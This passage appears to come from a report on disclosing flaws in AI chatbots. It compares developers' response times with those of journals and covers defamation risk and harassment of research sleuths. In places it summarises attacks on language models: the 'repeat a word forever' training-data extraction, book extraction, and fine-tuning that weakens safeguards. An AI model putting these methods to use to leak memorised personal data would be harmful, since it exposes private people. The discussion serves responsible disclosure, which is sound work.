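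### Why publishers are slow, and whether AI developers have the same reasons

Journals often wait for someone else to investigate. The usual procedure, which the Committee on Publication Ethics sets out for its members, is to ask the authors for an explanation and, if that isn't satisfactory, to ask their university to investigate. The university employs the authors and may have received grants for their work, so it has reasons to move slowly. Grey, Avenell, Bolland and two colleagues proposed a sensible way around this in *Nature* in 2020. They argued that a journal should first decide whether a paper is reliable, which it can often do from the paper itself, and leave the question of misconduct to others.

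AI developers have much less excuse for waiting. A developer controls the model and has records of how people use it, so it can test the student's prompt the same day. The exception is a company that builds its chatbot on another company's model, which may be able to add a filter but must ask its supplier for a deeper repair.

Publishers also fear lawsuits. In 2015, the diabetes researcher Mario Saad sued the American Diabetes Association to stop it from retracting his papers. A court refused to block the retractions, and the association went ahead the following year, but a case like this makes other publishers more cautious. An AI developer faces a different legal risk when it admits a flaw in its own chatbot. It isn't accusing a named scientist of anything, but a written admission could help a customer or regulator who later takes action against it, so its lawyers have a reason to keep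 replies vague.

The third reason is a shortage of staff. Small integrity teams get more and more complaints, and AI companies have the same difficulty when many poor reports arrive. But staffing doesn't explain years of delay at a large publisher. At six hours each, checking the 782 papers in Bik's 2016 study would take about 4,700 hours, or less than three years of work for one person. Split among the 40 journals that published them, that is about three weeks of work per journal. Leading AI developers can afford people to answer reports, so when they leave one unanswered for a long time, it is mostly because they give it low priority.

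Publishers probably delay mainly because they lose little by it. A journal keeps the fee for a flawed paper, and other researchers may go on citing the paper. Penalties are possible but uncommon. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that the US National Library of Medicine had put *Scientific Reports*, another Springer Nature journal, on hold in its PubMed database while it re-evaluated the journal.

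AI developers, too, often lose little by delaying. Business customers may ask about security flaws before they sign a contract, but few people would notice if a company ignored a report of biased answers for six months. Governments are starting to require companies to report serious incidents, as Longpre and colleagues note, but a duty to inform a regulator does not oblige a company to answer the person who found the flaw. A publication deadline is therefore one of the few ways an outsider can put pressure on a company.

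### How AI developers respond

There is little data on how AI developers responded to flaw reports in 2025 and 2026. The main comparisons describe developers' reporting forms and published policies, which don't show whether companies do what they promise. There seems to be no AI equivalent of Project Zero's tracker, which records when each flaw was reported and fixed.

The closest thing to a test of how companies respond to reports is the work by Ahmed and colleagues on extracting books from chatbots. Three of the four companies acknowledged the message, and the method still worked on some of the systems after 90 days. This is useful evidence because the companies received similar reports at the same time, but four companies and one kind of flaw aren't enough to rank companies by their responses.

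Some reports lead to repairs. The German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots before state elections in 2024. Its report, *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, credits the research with substantially improving Microsoft Copilot's safeguards on German election questions. The group found it much harder to investigate other chatbots because it couldn't get enough data.

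A fair comparison of companies' response times would be relatively simple to arrange. Researchers could agree on 20 minor flaws that affect several chatbots, report them to each company through its official channel, and record how long each reply and repair took. Half the reports could come from a well-known university and half from people with no affiliation. To avoid wasting engineers' time, researchers should use real flaws they would have reported anyway.

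### When the developer disputes the test

A company can also respond by saying that the test was wrong, as happened just before the November 2026 US midterm elections. Testers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had asked seven chatbots about voting. In October, 14% of the answers about practical matters, such as how and when to vote, were wrong or out of date, according to McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The error rate was about one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

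Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, or API. Some of the safeguards that ordinary users get may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft instead said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic raised a reasonable objection. A company may add election information to its public chatbot through a separate feature, and someone who tests the underlying model through the developer interface won't see it. For example, Anthropic announced a trial in February 2024 of a pop-up that would send people with election questions to a voting information site, as Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* describes.

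But the nonprofit gave the right kind of answer, because if the error rate is similar on the website, missing safeguards can't explain most of the errors. Publishing the questions, dates, settings and error rates separately for each interface would settle the matter by letting Anthropic or anyone else repeat the test.

Results from a developer interface are useful even if the public website does better, because other companies use that interface to build products for voters. Meta called the 2024 Proof News test "meaningless" because it thought the testers should have used a different product. The criticism would have been more helpful if Meta had included its own error rate for that product. A developer that disputes a method can usually run a better test more easily than the finder can.

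The student should expect the same argument. If one company says the leak occurs only through its developer interface, the student can show results from its website or ask the coordinator to check. If the company is right, the report should describe the leak as a danger to people who use products built on the model.

### What must change for AI

AI flaws often don't fit the software timeline, in which a vendor fixes a flaw, proves that the fix works and then lets everyone discuss it.

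Some flaws have no complete fix. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever could make it produce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published after 90 days. Their paper distinguished between stopping an attack and repairing the weakness behind it. A filter can block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model still contains the memorized text, and a different prompt may bring it out. The hypothetical student's three companies could all block the reported prompt within a week without repairing the underlying weakness.

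A company should therefore describe a fix in numbers. Suppose the student's prompt produced personal data in 30 of 200 attempts, a rate of 15%. If the company tries the prompt 20 times after the fix and sees no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. It would need about 300 attempts without a leak to show that the rate is below 1%. The company can run these tests on its own systems without exposing anyone's address to outsiders. It should also try variations of the prompt, because a lack of leaks with the original wording may only mean the company has blocked that wording.

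A flaw can also return, because developers often retrain and replace their models, and an improvement in one version may not carry over to the next. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions, but GPT-3.5 answered 8% of them in June, up from 2% in March. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that customers can weaken a model's safeguards by training it further on ordinary, harmless text. A company should keep each accepted report as a permanent test and run it on every new version before release.

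The greatest difficulty is that publishing a flaw can give attackers a working attack. Project Zero's team argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws does little harm, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes considerable skill. That argument doesn't apply to a jailbreak prompt, which anyone can copy and paste. It is also weaker for the student's leak, because a stalker could use the prompt without technical knowledge.

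This is a reason to limit what becomes public at the deadline, but not to delay disclosure indefinitely. Project Zero's early announcements show that a finder can name the product and the date of a report without helping attackers much. After 90 days, the student could disclose that a company's chatbot leaks personal data and hasn't been fixed, but keep the prompt private. This would still put public pressure on the company, with less risk to the people whose data leaked.

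### A broken embargo

An embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until a set date, can fail when many people know the secret. In October 2026, a leak broke an embargo at the PHP project, which maintains the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they didn't seem exploitable, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, adds that a small team of maintainers had known about the issue.

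In 2026 the security firm Calif, with help from AI, developed working attacks and told the PHP Foundation. The two sides planned to publish on Thursday, 22 October. On 20 October an anonymous user posted about the flaws on the forum Hacker News. The post soon came down, but screenshots of it and an image of the attack tool had already spread. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and complained that "we were all supposed to wait until Thursday". The maintainers released the fixes a day early, on 21 October.

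The leak warned people but didn't tell them accurately how to protect themselves. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the rumors were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details. People repeatedly recommended changing one setting, while nobody mentioned the temporary measure that worked. When the patches arrived, website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP and where to get the update (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

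The leak was not to blame for everything that followed. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempted attack to 17 October, three days before the public leak, so somebody had either found the flaws independently or obtained the information earlier. Widespread attempts began only after the patches came out. At the end of the month, Whittaker judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of hacked websites.

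The student's plan to tell three companies and a coordinator carries a similar risk, because each of them may tell others. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties for this reason, and also because sharing can slow patches. The student can't avoid the risk entirely, since all three chatbots leak, but can ask each company to limit the report to the people working on the fix. The companies should also agree in advance what to do if the news gets out. Each would need to prepare a temporary measure, such as blocking the known prompt, and a short public statement with correct advice.

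Developers that host their own models have an advantage over the PHP maintainers here. Each can install a fix for all its users as soon as the fix is ready, without announcing it, so nobody has to wait for the slowest company. A company that has released a model's weights can't do this, because it doesn't control the copies other people have downloaded. It has to warn those people, and the warning may help attackers.

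PHP's maintainers might also have avoided the emergency if they had reviewed their 2024 decision as attack methods improved. AI is making it easier to turn an apparently harmless bug into a working attack, so a recipient that decides not to fix a flaw should set a date to look at it again.

### Duties a recipient should accept

Nobody can check a promise to "take reports seriously", so the duties below use specific numbers, taken from existing practice where possible. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, RCE Security sets a 14-day limit for a first response, and Project Zero sets a 90-day deadline, which is also the usual period in Longpre and colleagues' model safe harbor.

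| Duty | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge each report within three business days and give it a case number | The finder has a dated copy of the report and the reply |
| Decide within 14 days whether to accept the report, and explain the decision in writing | The finder can show the decision to a coordinator or publish it |
| Let the finder publish a description after 90 days, even if the company hasn't replied | The company's policy states the number of days and counts them from the day the finder sent the report |
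| Shorten the deadline to seven days if people are already misusing the flaw | The finder or coordinator can compare the date of the first evidence of misuse with the date of the company's response |
| Report how often the flaw occurred before and after the fix, with the number of attempts, the model version and the product | The finder or coordinator repeats the test |
| Test for the flaw again in every new version of the model | The company publishes the result under the case number when it releases the version |
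| If it disputes the method, name the product and settings it considers correct and give its own results for them | Anyone with an account can run the same questions |
| Review a decision not to fix a flaw at least once a year | The company publishes the date and result of each review under the case number |
| Publish response figures every six months | Coordinators and bounty platforms compare the figures with their own records |

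The response figures should include rejected and unanswered reports, because a company could otherwise improve its average by refusing difficult cases. They should also give the age of the oldest unresolved report, since the average could be 20 days even if one company had left the leak in the student's case open for a year.

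## Publishing a finding and defending it in court

After 90 days, the student can tell the public that a company's chatbot leaks personal data. The company might then sue for *defamation*, claiming that a false statement damaged its reputation. Unlike anti-hacking and contract claims, which concern how the student tested the chatbot, a defamation claim concerns what the student wrote. Researchers and companies that sue over scientific criticism in the United States usually lose, but winning can take a critic years and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

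### What a company would have to prove

American defamation law differs between states, but whoever sues generally has to prove that:

- the finder made a false statement of fact;
- somebody other than the person or company criticized received it;
- the finder was at fault, at least by taking too little care over the truth;
- the statement caused harm, such as damage to a reputation.

A private report to a company about its own chatbot doesn't meet the second condition, because nobody else has seen it. Sending a copy to a coordinator or another company meets it.

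An opinion can't be false in the legal sense, but adding "I think" to an accusation doesn't by itself make it an opinion. If the student writes "I think the company is hiding other leaks", readers may assume that the student has inside information. It is much safer to write that the company ignored three emails in 90 days and that the student therefore thinks it is avoiding the problem, because readers can judge that conclusion for themselves. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in *Gino v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), a case over faked research data, that courts should protect opinions as long as speakers share the facts behind them.

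The standard of fault depends on who is suing. A private person normally has to show only carelessness. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public figures have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. The Supreme Court declined to reconsider that rule in June 2026, although two justices disagreed, according to The News International's *Alan Dershowitz loses Supreme Court appeal over CNN defamation claim* (2026).

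A leading AI developer would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about its chatbot's safety, since it advertises the chatbot and often speaks about safety. It is harder to predict whether a court would consider an individual scientist a public figure. One court decided that Carlo Croce, a cancer researcher with more than 400 publications, was not a public figure, while another decided that Mark Jacobson, a Stanford engineer with fewer than half as many, was. Jacobson had also written several books and appeared on David Letterman's television show.

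A company could instead claim that the student had disparaged its product, but it would then usually have to prove specific financial losses. In 1970 *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and the trial judge found the statement false because the sound moved along the wall. In 1984, fourteen years after the review, the magazine's publisher won in the Supreme Court because Bose had not shown that the publisher knew the description was wrong or had been reckless.

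### How the law differs abroad

In Switzerland defamation is a crime, and the accused generally has to prove that the statement was true or that there were good reasons to believe it. About a dozen American states also have criminal defamation laws, but prosecutors rarely use them.

In England, defamation is a civil matter, but the defendant must prove that the statement is true. A 2013 reform requires a company suing there to show serious financial loss. It also protects peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals unless the author acted with malice. A student could use this protection if they published the leak in such a journal, but not on a blog.

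People anywhere can read a blog post, so a finder may be sued in a country with less favorable law. Under a 2010 federal statute, American courts refuse to enforce foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. This protects a finder's assets in the United States but not property or a job elsewhere.

### The Data Colada case

Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joseph Simmons are business-school professors who check published research on their blog, Data Colada. In 2021 they told Harvard that they had found evidence of fabricated data in four papers by Francesca Gino, a well-known professor at its business school who studied dishonesty. Harvard investigated for about a year and a half, concluded that Gino had committed misconduct and put her on unpaid leave. She denies altering any data.

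The professors published four posts about the papers in June 2023. The first examined an experiment on whether people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Some rows in the spreadsheet were out of order, and a hidden record in the Excel file suggested that someone had moved them from one experimental group to another. The professors posted the data so that readers could check this inference.

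In August 2023 Gino sued the three professors, Harvard and the dean of its business school for $25 million. The professors' supporters started a fundraising campaign, which had more than 2,600 donors within a month. In *Data Litigada* (2023), the professors wrote that the money let them "pursue what's right instead of what's most affordable". Their three universities had agreed to support them for "at least the initial stage". The campaign eventually raised more than $378,000, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education's *She Sued the Sleuths Who Found Fraud in Her Data* (2024).

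They asked the judge to dismiss the case before *discovery*, the expensive stage in which each side must hand over documents. As they explained in *Our (First?) Day In Court* (2024), the judge had to decide at this point only whether Gino had described a valid legal claim, not whether anyone had faked data. They argued that their posts gave opinions based on public facts, and that Gino was a public figure. Her own complaint had called her "an internationally renowned behavioral scientist".

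On 11 September 2024, thirteen months after the suit began, Judge Myong Joun dismissed the defamation claims against Harvard and all the claims against the professors. He found that Gino was a public figure, and that Harvard's notices to journals had expressed its view of the evidence in a "measured and professional" tone. In the notices, Harvard said it believed the data were invalid but didn't accuse Gino of changing them. It also explained the basis for that belief at length, as the court noted in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Harvard Professor’s Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge* (2024).

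The professors then asked the court to make Gino or her former lawyers pay their legal costs. Joun refused in July 2025 (Byrne, 2025, *Francesca Gino Wins A Round In Her Continuing Courtroom Drama*). He had called the defamation claims "weak", but a federal judge can use this power to award costs only if someone has clearly acted in bad faith or to harass an opponent. The professors, their donors and their universities therefore had to pay the cost of defending a suit that Gino had lost at the first stage.

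Gino's case against Harvard continued, mainly over her employment contract and alleged sex discrimination. *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026) reports that Joun rejected her eight remaining claims and canceled the trial in early November 2026. He upheld Harvard's power to revoke her tenure, which it had done in 2025, but stressed that he was not deciding whether she had committed misconduct. He also found that her allegation of a secret deal between the dean and the bloggers rested only on hearsay from another professor. The bloggers' conduct was therefore still in dispute two years after they had left the case.

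Gino has asked Joun to reconsider the contract claim, and Harvard is suing her for defamation, alleging that she gave it a falsified dataset to defend herself. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, reported on 30 November that the case still had no final judgment. Plaintiffs usually can't appeal an early dismissal until there is one, so Gino may still be able to challenge the bloggers' victory.

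### A sleuth convicted and then cleared

Solal Pirelli, a software engineer in Lausanne, Switzerland, had a harder time in court. In 2022 he noticed odd citations in conference proceedings published by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computing society. Some papers cited Shadi Aljawarneh, a Jordanian computer scientist who had chaired most of the conferences, more than 100 times each. Pirelli reported the problem to ACM in October 2022 and sent more examples later. After hearing nothing, he published a blog post in January 2023.

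In the post, Pirelli accused Aljawarneh of artificially inflating his citation count and benefiting from it in his career. Aljawarneh filed a criminal complaint. The authorities rejected it at first, but he appealed successfully, and on 20 June 2025 a Lausanne court convicted Pirelli of defamation. The court objected that Pirelli had gone beyond criticizing the quality of the work and alleged scientific fraud. According to Horizons' *Whistleblower convicted of defamation*, the court imposed a penalty of 5,000 Swiss francs in place of 50 days in jail, plus a fine of 400 francs, and ordered him to pay 5,000 francs toward Aljawarneh's legal costs.

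Less than three months later, ACM began retracting papers Pirelli had flagged, for "citation falsification". He told Retraction Watch that dozens more remained. ACM eventually retracted 38. In October 2025 it wrote to Pirelli that it had found "clear and convincing evidence" that Aljawarneh had repeatedly broken its publication rules.

An appeals court overturned the conviction in January 2026 and published its reasons on 1 May. The court relied heavily on ACM's letter and decided that the conduct ACM described could broadly be called scientific fraud. Retraction Watch's *Swiss court clears sleuth in defamation case, awards him legal costs* reported that Aljawarneh must pay Pirelli's expenses of about 27,000 francs ($35,000). He had 30 days to appeal to Switzerland's highest court.

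Unlike the Data Colada professors, Pirelli recovered his expenses, but only after a conviction and three years of uncertainty. Because ACM was slow to finish its investigation, he went through the first trial without his best evidence. An AI developer that leaves a report unanswered can put a finder in the same position, because the developer's logs may be the best proof that the finder was right.

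An acquittal may not end a dispute. People who reported on a Swiss company's fuel trading in Libya won a second acquittal in January 2026, but the company has also brought a civil claim for $1.8 million, according to TRIAL International's *Defamation Lawsuit by Kolmar Group AG* (2026).

### How nine American cases ended

The Gino case is one of nine leading American defamation cases over alleged misconduct in research. The defendants won eight of them.

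| Case | Defendant and dispute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Croce v. Sanders | A sleuth who called image fabrication and plagiarism in a researcher's papers "routine" | The sleuth won; his statements were true or opinion |
| Croce v. New York Times | A newspaper that reported the same allegations | The newspaper won; it had presented both sides |
| Gino v. Harvard | A university and three bloggers | The judge dismissed the defamation claims |
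| Saad v. American Diabetes Association | A publisher that posted a warning about papers | The publisher won; the warning was opinion |
| Anversa v. Partners HealthCare | Institutions that told journals about an unfinished investigation | The case ended without a ruling on the merits |
| Jacobson v. Clack | A scientist who criticized another's paper, and his publisher | Jacobson dropped the suit and had to pay legal fees |
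| Kreipke v. Wayne State University | A university president who wrote about a dismissal for misconduct | State immunity protected the president |
| Sarkar v. Doe | Anonymous critics on PubPeer | The court refused to reveal their names |
| Rossi v. Dudek | A thesis adviser who accused a doctoral student of falsifying data | A jury awarded the student $160,000 |

The adviser in the last case had access to the student's data but failed to produce evidence for his accusation. He also repeated the accusation to people with no role in the dispute, including his daughter. A finder who tests a claim, keeps records and reports it to those who can act is in a very different position from the adviser.

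These cases don't show that a critic has an eight in nine chance of winning, because a list of court cases leaves out people who delete a post after receiving a lawyer's letter and people who decide not to publish. A successful defense can also be slow. David Sanders, the sleuth whom Croce sued, waited almost four years, from March 2017 to February 2021.

### Suits to force a retraction

A company can also sue the publisher. Global Plasma Solutions, which makes air-cleaning equipment, sued Elsevier for $1 billion in 2022 for refusing to retract a paper about the company's technology. It alleged that the authors had left out data and that Elsevier had published the paper knowing it had failed peer review.

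The court set a trial date for the case and imposed a $10,000 sanction on Elsevier, according to Retraction Watch's *Defamation suit demanding Elsevier retract paper heads closer to trial* (2026). On 22 October 2026, a federal judge dismissed the case because the suing company's evidence was too weak for a trial, according to Retraction Watch's *Federal U.S. judge tosses $1 billion defamation lawsuit against Elsevier* (2026).

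A publisher as large as Elsevier can afford four years of litigation, but a small journal might retract a sound paper to avoid it. Authors can also be sued. A subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson sued researchers over their work on talc, and a judge ruled in the researchers' favor in 2026, according to Law360's *Defamation Litigation Roundup*. A doctoral student who publishes the leak in a journal could therefore be sued too, and the publisher might not pay for the student's lawyer.

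### When a technology company sues

Technology companies can sue critics on other grounds. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, published research about hate speech on the social network X. X sued for breach of contract and unauthorized access to data, among other things, and blamed the group for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. X did not sue for defamation, so it did not have to prove that anything in the research was false.

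Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He struck out the state claims under a California law against suits meant to silence critics, and found that X had not described a loss that the anti-hacking law covers. X appealed the ruling.

A second suit went differently. Media Matters, another nonprofit, had shown that advertisements on X could appear beside pro-Nazi posts. X sued it in Texas in November 2023, complaining that the testers had produced these results artificially by following extremist accounts and refreshing the page many times. In August 2024 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed. Media Matters had laid off staff that May, and by mid-2025 it had spent about $15 million on legal fees in disputes with X and government officials, according to The New York Times.

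This complaint about artificial results matters to AI finders because a safety test often involves trying many unusual prompts until one works. A company could object that no ordinary customer would ever see the answer. The student can answer this objection in advance by publishing the number of attempts and explaining that the prompt was unusual. The risk of a suit isn't remote, since X now has the same owner as xAI, whose rules for security researchers contain no promise not to sue.

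### Paying for a defense

A finder who wins in court can still be ruined by legal fees. In May 2026 an Indiana judge ordered a professor to pay $200,000 in legal fees after she lost a libel suit against a student newspaper (Volokh 2026, *Notre Dame Pro-Abortion-Rights Professor Ordered to Pay $200K in Fees*). A doctoral student with a stipend of $40,000 a year would need five years' income to pay that bill. The newspaper could recover the money because Indiana has a law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which are suits meant to silence critics.

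Most American states now have such laws, and California's is among the strongest. A defendant can ask for dismissal at the start, which normally puts discovery on hold. The plaintiff then has to show that the claim has a reasonable chance of success, and a defendant who wins can recover legal fees. This discourages weak suits because the plaintiff risks paying both sides' legal fees.

But protection depends on where the plaintiff sues. Massachusetts's law mainly covers people petitioning the government, so it didn't apply well to the Data Colada posts. The federal appeals court that covers Texas has refused to apply Texas's law in federal cases, which helps explain why X's second suit lasted longer than its first. A federal law providing for early dismissal and automatic payment of fees would remove much of this difference.

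The European Union adopted its own rules in 2024, and member countries had until May 2026 to put them into national law. The rules require countries to let judges dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the plaintiff pay the costs. They cover only civil cases with a cross-border element, so they would not have helped Pirelli, who faced a criminal case in a country outside the EU.

Donations can fill some of the gaps, but the Data Colada professors were already known to thousands of academics, and few students could raise $378,000. A standing fund is more dependable because it doesn't require the finder to be popular. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, set up in 2023, helps pay lawyers for people who face legal trouble over good-faith security research, though testing an AI system for biased answers might not qualify.

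Media liability insurance also covers defamation claims, as do some personal policies, though those often exclude professional work. The finder has to buy the policy before the dispute starts. The insurer may have the right to settle, and might prefer a cheap settlement that requires the finder to withdraw a correct report. Before buying a policy, the student should ask who decides whether to settle, and whether the policy covers research, blog posts and suits in other countries.

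A university can give better protection if it agrees to treat the work as part of the researcher's job. The Data Colada professors had the support of three employers. A former president of Pirelli's old university testified for him, but Aljawarneh's lawyer responded by announcing plans to pursue the university too. Universities may also hesitate to cover students, who aren't always employees, so a student should get a written answer about coverage before publishing. Universities could make this easier by promising to defend any student if the student's supervisor and the university's legal office have approved the publication.

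AI developers should also promise not to sue over a published finding unless the finder knew it was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Their current safe harbors mostly cover testing, and it is unclear whether they would prevent a defamation suit over a blog post. A company that is a public figure would give up very little by making this promise, because American law already requires it to prove that the finder knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the truth.

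### Wording that states the evidence

Careful wording is the cheapest protection. Suppose the student's draft contains this sentence:

> Company A knowingly built its chatbot on stolen private data and lied about its safety.

The student has no evidence for most of this. "Stolen" suggests a crime, although the company may have collected the text from public websites. "Knowingly" and "lied" are claims about what people at the company were thinking, which a prompt cannot reveal. A defensible version would be:

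> On 3 March, one unusual prompt made Company A's chatbot give what looked like a private person's contact details in 30 of 200 attempts, so I believe its privacy safeguards are unreliable.

The first half states facts that the student can prove with a log. The second half is an opinion whose basis readers can see. The student could add the model version, the date of the report to the company and the company's reply. If the company had publicly said that its chatbot never reveals personal data, the student could quote that statement beside the results without calling it a lie.

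Some American judges allow stronger language. In Sanders's case, an appeals court treated words such as "reckless" and "knowingly" as imprecise value judgments, and therefore as opinion. But the Lausanne court convicted Pirelli over an accusation of fraud, and the student can't know in advance which country's judges will read the post. Even in America, careful wording doesn't always prevent a lawsuit. The Data Colada professors had laid out their evidence in detail, and Gino sued them anyway. Careful wording does improve the chance of getting a suit dismissed before discovery.

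If a writer never mentions intent despite strong evidence that someone acted deliberately, readers may think it was an innocent mistake. A finder who has such evidence, for example an internal email, should take legal advice and then publish the relevant passage. Most people who test AI systems from outside have no such evidence and lose little by leaving intent out.

An opinion is safest when readers can see all the facts behind it, but the student has to keep the prompt and the leaked details private. Before publishing, the student should give the prompt and the log to the coordinator or a lawyer, and say in the post that an independent person has them. If the company then denies that the leak happened, someone other than the student can repeat the test.

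## Protecting finders from harassment and retaliation

Without filing a lawsuit, a finder's opponents can send insults, post the finder's home address, complain to an employer or accuse the finder of misconduct. A government can also threaten a foreign researcher's right to stay in the country. Careful wording won't prevent any of this. The student should be ready for some of it after publishing the leak, particularly if one of the companies has devoted fans.

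### Online abuse and a published address

In March 2020 a team led by the French microbiologist Didier Raoult published a small trial that seemed to show that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, helped COVID-19 patients. About a week later Elisabeth Bik, the sleuth known for finding duplicated images, wrote on her blog that the paper left out unfavorable data and that its timeline was mathematically impossible. She later questioned images and methods in other papers by Raoult's group.

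Raoult and a coauthor called Bik a "witch hunter", a "mercenary" and a "crazy woman", according to RealClearPolicy's *This Powerful COVID Scientist Came After a Data Sleuth* (2021). In April 2021 Raoult's colleague Éric Chabrière announced that they had filed a criminal complaint accusing Bik of harassment, blackmail and extortion. The complaint also named Boris Barbour, a neurobiologist who helps run PubPeer. Chabrière posted a picture of the complaint on Twitter that showed Bik's home address. Bik said she had been harassed on Twitter for months, according to *Image sleuth faces legal threats*.

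More than 1,400 researchers signed an open letter supporting Bik. In *Scientific-Image Sleuth Faces Legal Action for Criticizing Papers*, Else (2021) reports a PubPeer spokesperson saying that a successful legal action could discourage criticism of published papers generally. COMETS (2021), the ethics committee of Barbour's employer, the French research agency CNRS, stated that Bik had submitted her questions to PubPeer "in complete transparency". A university could easily publish a similar statement about the student, and future employers who searched for the student's name would find it alongside the insults.

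Journals took much longer to respond. Retraction Watch's *Embattled researcher Didier Raoult earns dozens more expressions of concern* (2024) reports that by April 2024 one journal had attached warnings of possible unreliability, called expressions of concern, to just over 100 papers by Raoult's group, and that Raoult had received his tenth retraction. That was three years after Bik's address became public, so an employer that waits for journals to decide who was right will be too late to help.

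### Complaints to employers

ScienceGuardians, an anonymous group that calls its website an online "journal club", publishes what it calls investigations of a "PubPeer Network Mob". It labeled the sleuth Kevin Patrick "Perpetrator 1" and attributed usernames to him that weren't his, according to Retraction Watch (2025). The group had 1,600 followers on X at the time, but Wafik El-Deiry, a cancer scientist with 16,700, often shared its posts. Bik, another of its targets, wrote in Science Integrity Digest's *ScienceGuardians, where disgruntled authors complain about PubPeer* (2025) that she thinks one or more disgruntled scientists with dozens of problematic papers run the account.

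The publisher Taylor & Francis hired the sleuth Nick Wise in January 2025. That September, the group accused him of having "infiltrated" the publisher's research integrity office. It sent his managers a "formal notice" asking whether he had disclosed his activity on PubPeer. Wise comments there under his real name, and the group counted 1,300 of his posts, so the publisher probably knew about them when it hired him.

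Ten days later the publisher replied that the group had provided no evidence. It offered to investigate if the group had any, and otherwise told the group to retract the claims or face possible legal action, according to Retraction Watch's *Taylor & Francis threatens legal action against anonymous group’s ‘highly defamatory’ claims* (2025). ScienceGuardians posted the reply online and repeated its allegations within two days.

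Other employers should copy the request for evidence, because it lets them take a complaint seriously without assuming it is true. The legal threat is harder to defend. Many sleuths use pseudonyms because they fear such threats, and the threat didn't stop the group. Taylor & Francis responded more usefully in a public statement, explaining that new members of the integrity team must disclose their past sleuthing and that nobody on the team can decide alone to retract a paper. These rules address the only reasonable worry behind the complaint, that a former sleuth might use the job to settle old disputes.

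People who study technology companies often face complaints about privacy or research ethics. CAT Lab's *Sustainably Managing Risks and Threats to Independent Research on Technology and Society* (2024) found that some of these complaints are more credible than others. The student is vulnerable to such a complaint because the test revealed a stranger's address. A company's supporter could tell the university that the student had collected personal data without consent, which would be partly true.

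Before publishing anything, the student should show a supervisor the ethics approval, the log of prompts and a record of what was deleted. With those documents, the university could answer a complaint in days. It should let the research continue in the meantime unless the complaint suggests somebody is in danger.

### How common retaliation is

In *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, half the respondents had received at least one legal threat. The two groups were equally likely to have received one, but criminals threatened journalists far more often. Most respondents did not withdraw or change their work.

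The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of people who study technology companies from outside, asked about threats for its 2025 report on the field. Nearly 70% of respondents reported threats to their safety or security.

Like the auditors interviewed about legal fears, the people who answered these surveys may not be typical, and neither survey was limited to people who test AI systems. Bounty platforms could run a better survey by asking everyone who reported an AI flaw in the past year, including those who had no trouble, what happened afterwards.

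### OpenAI's subpoenas to critics

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify, and a company involved in a lawsuit can often send one to people it isn't suing. In 2025, during its legal battle with Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The best-known recipients had mainly campaigned on AI regulation or OpenAI's restructuring rather than tested its models, but a company could also subpoena a finder.

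One of the nonprofits, Encode, had three full-time employees and had worked on SB 53 while California was still debating it. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) describes how a sheriff's deputy served a subpoena on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said OpenAI had demanded all his private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

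OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded that subpoenas are a standard part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said the company wanted to know whether the group was working with OpenAI's competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. An OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, said the goal was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

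The brief gave OpenAI some reason to ask Encode about its funding, but OpenAI could have asked only about money. Calvin said Musk does not fund Encode, and Johnston said he would have happily answered the same question. Demanding a group's contacts does more harm because people who speak to it in confidence may stop doing so. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a personal capacity that "this doesn't seem great".

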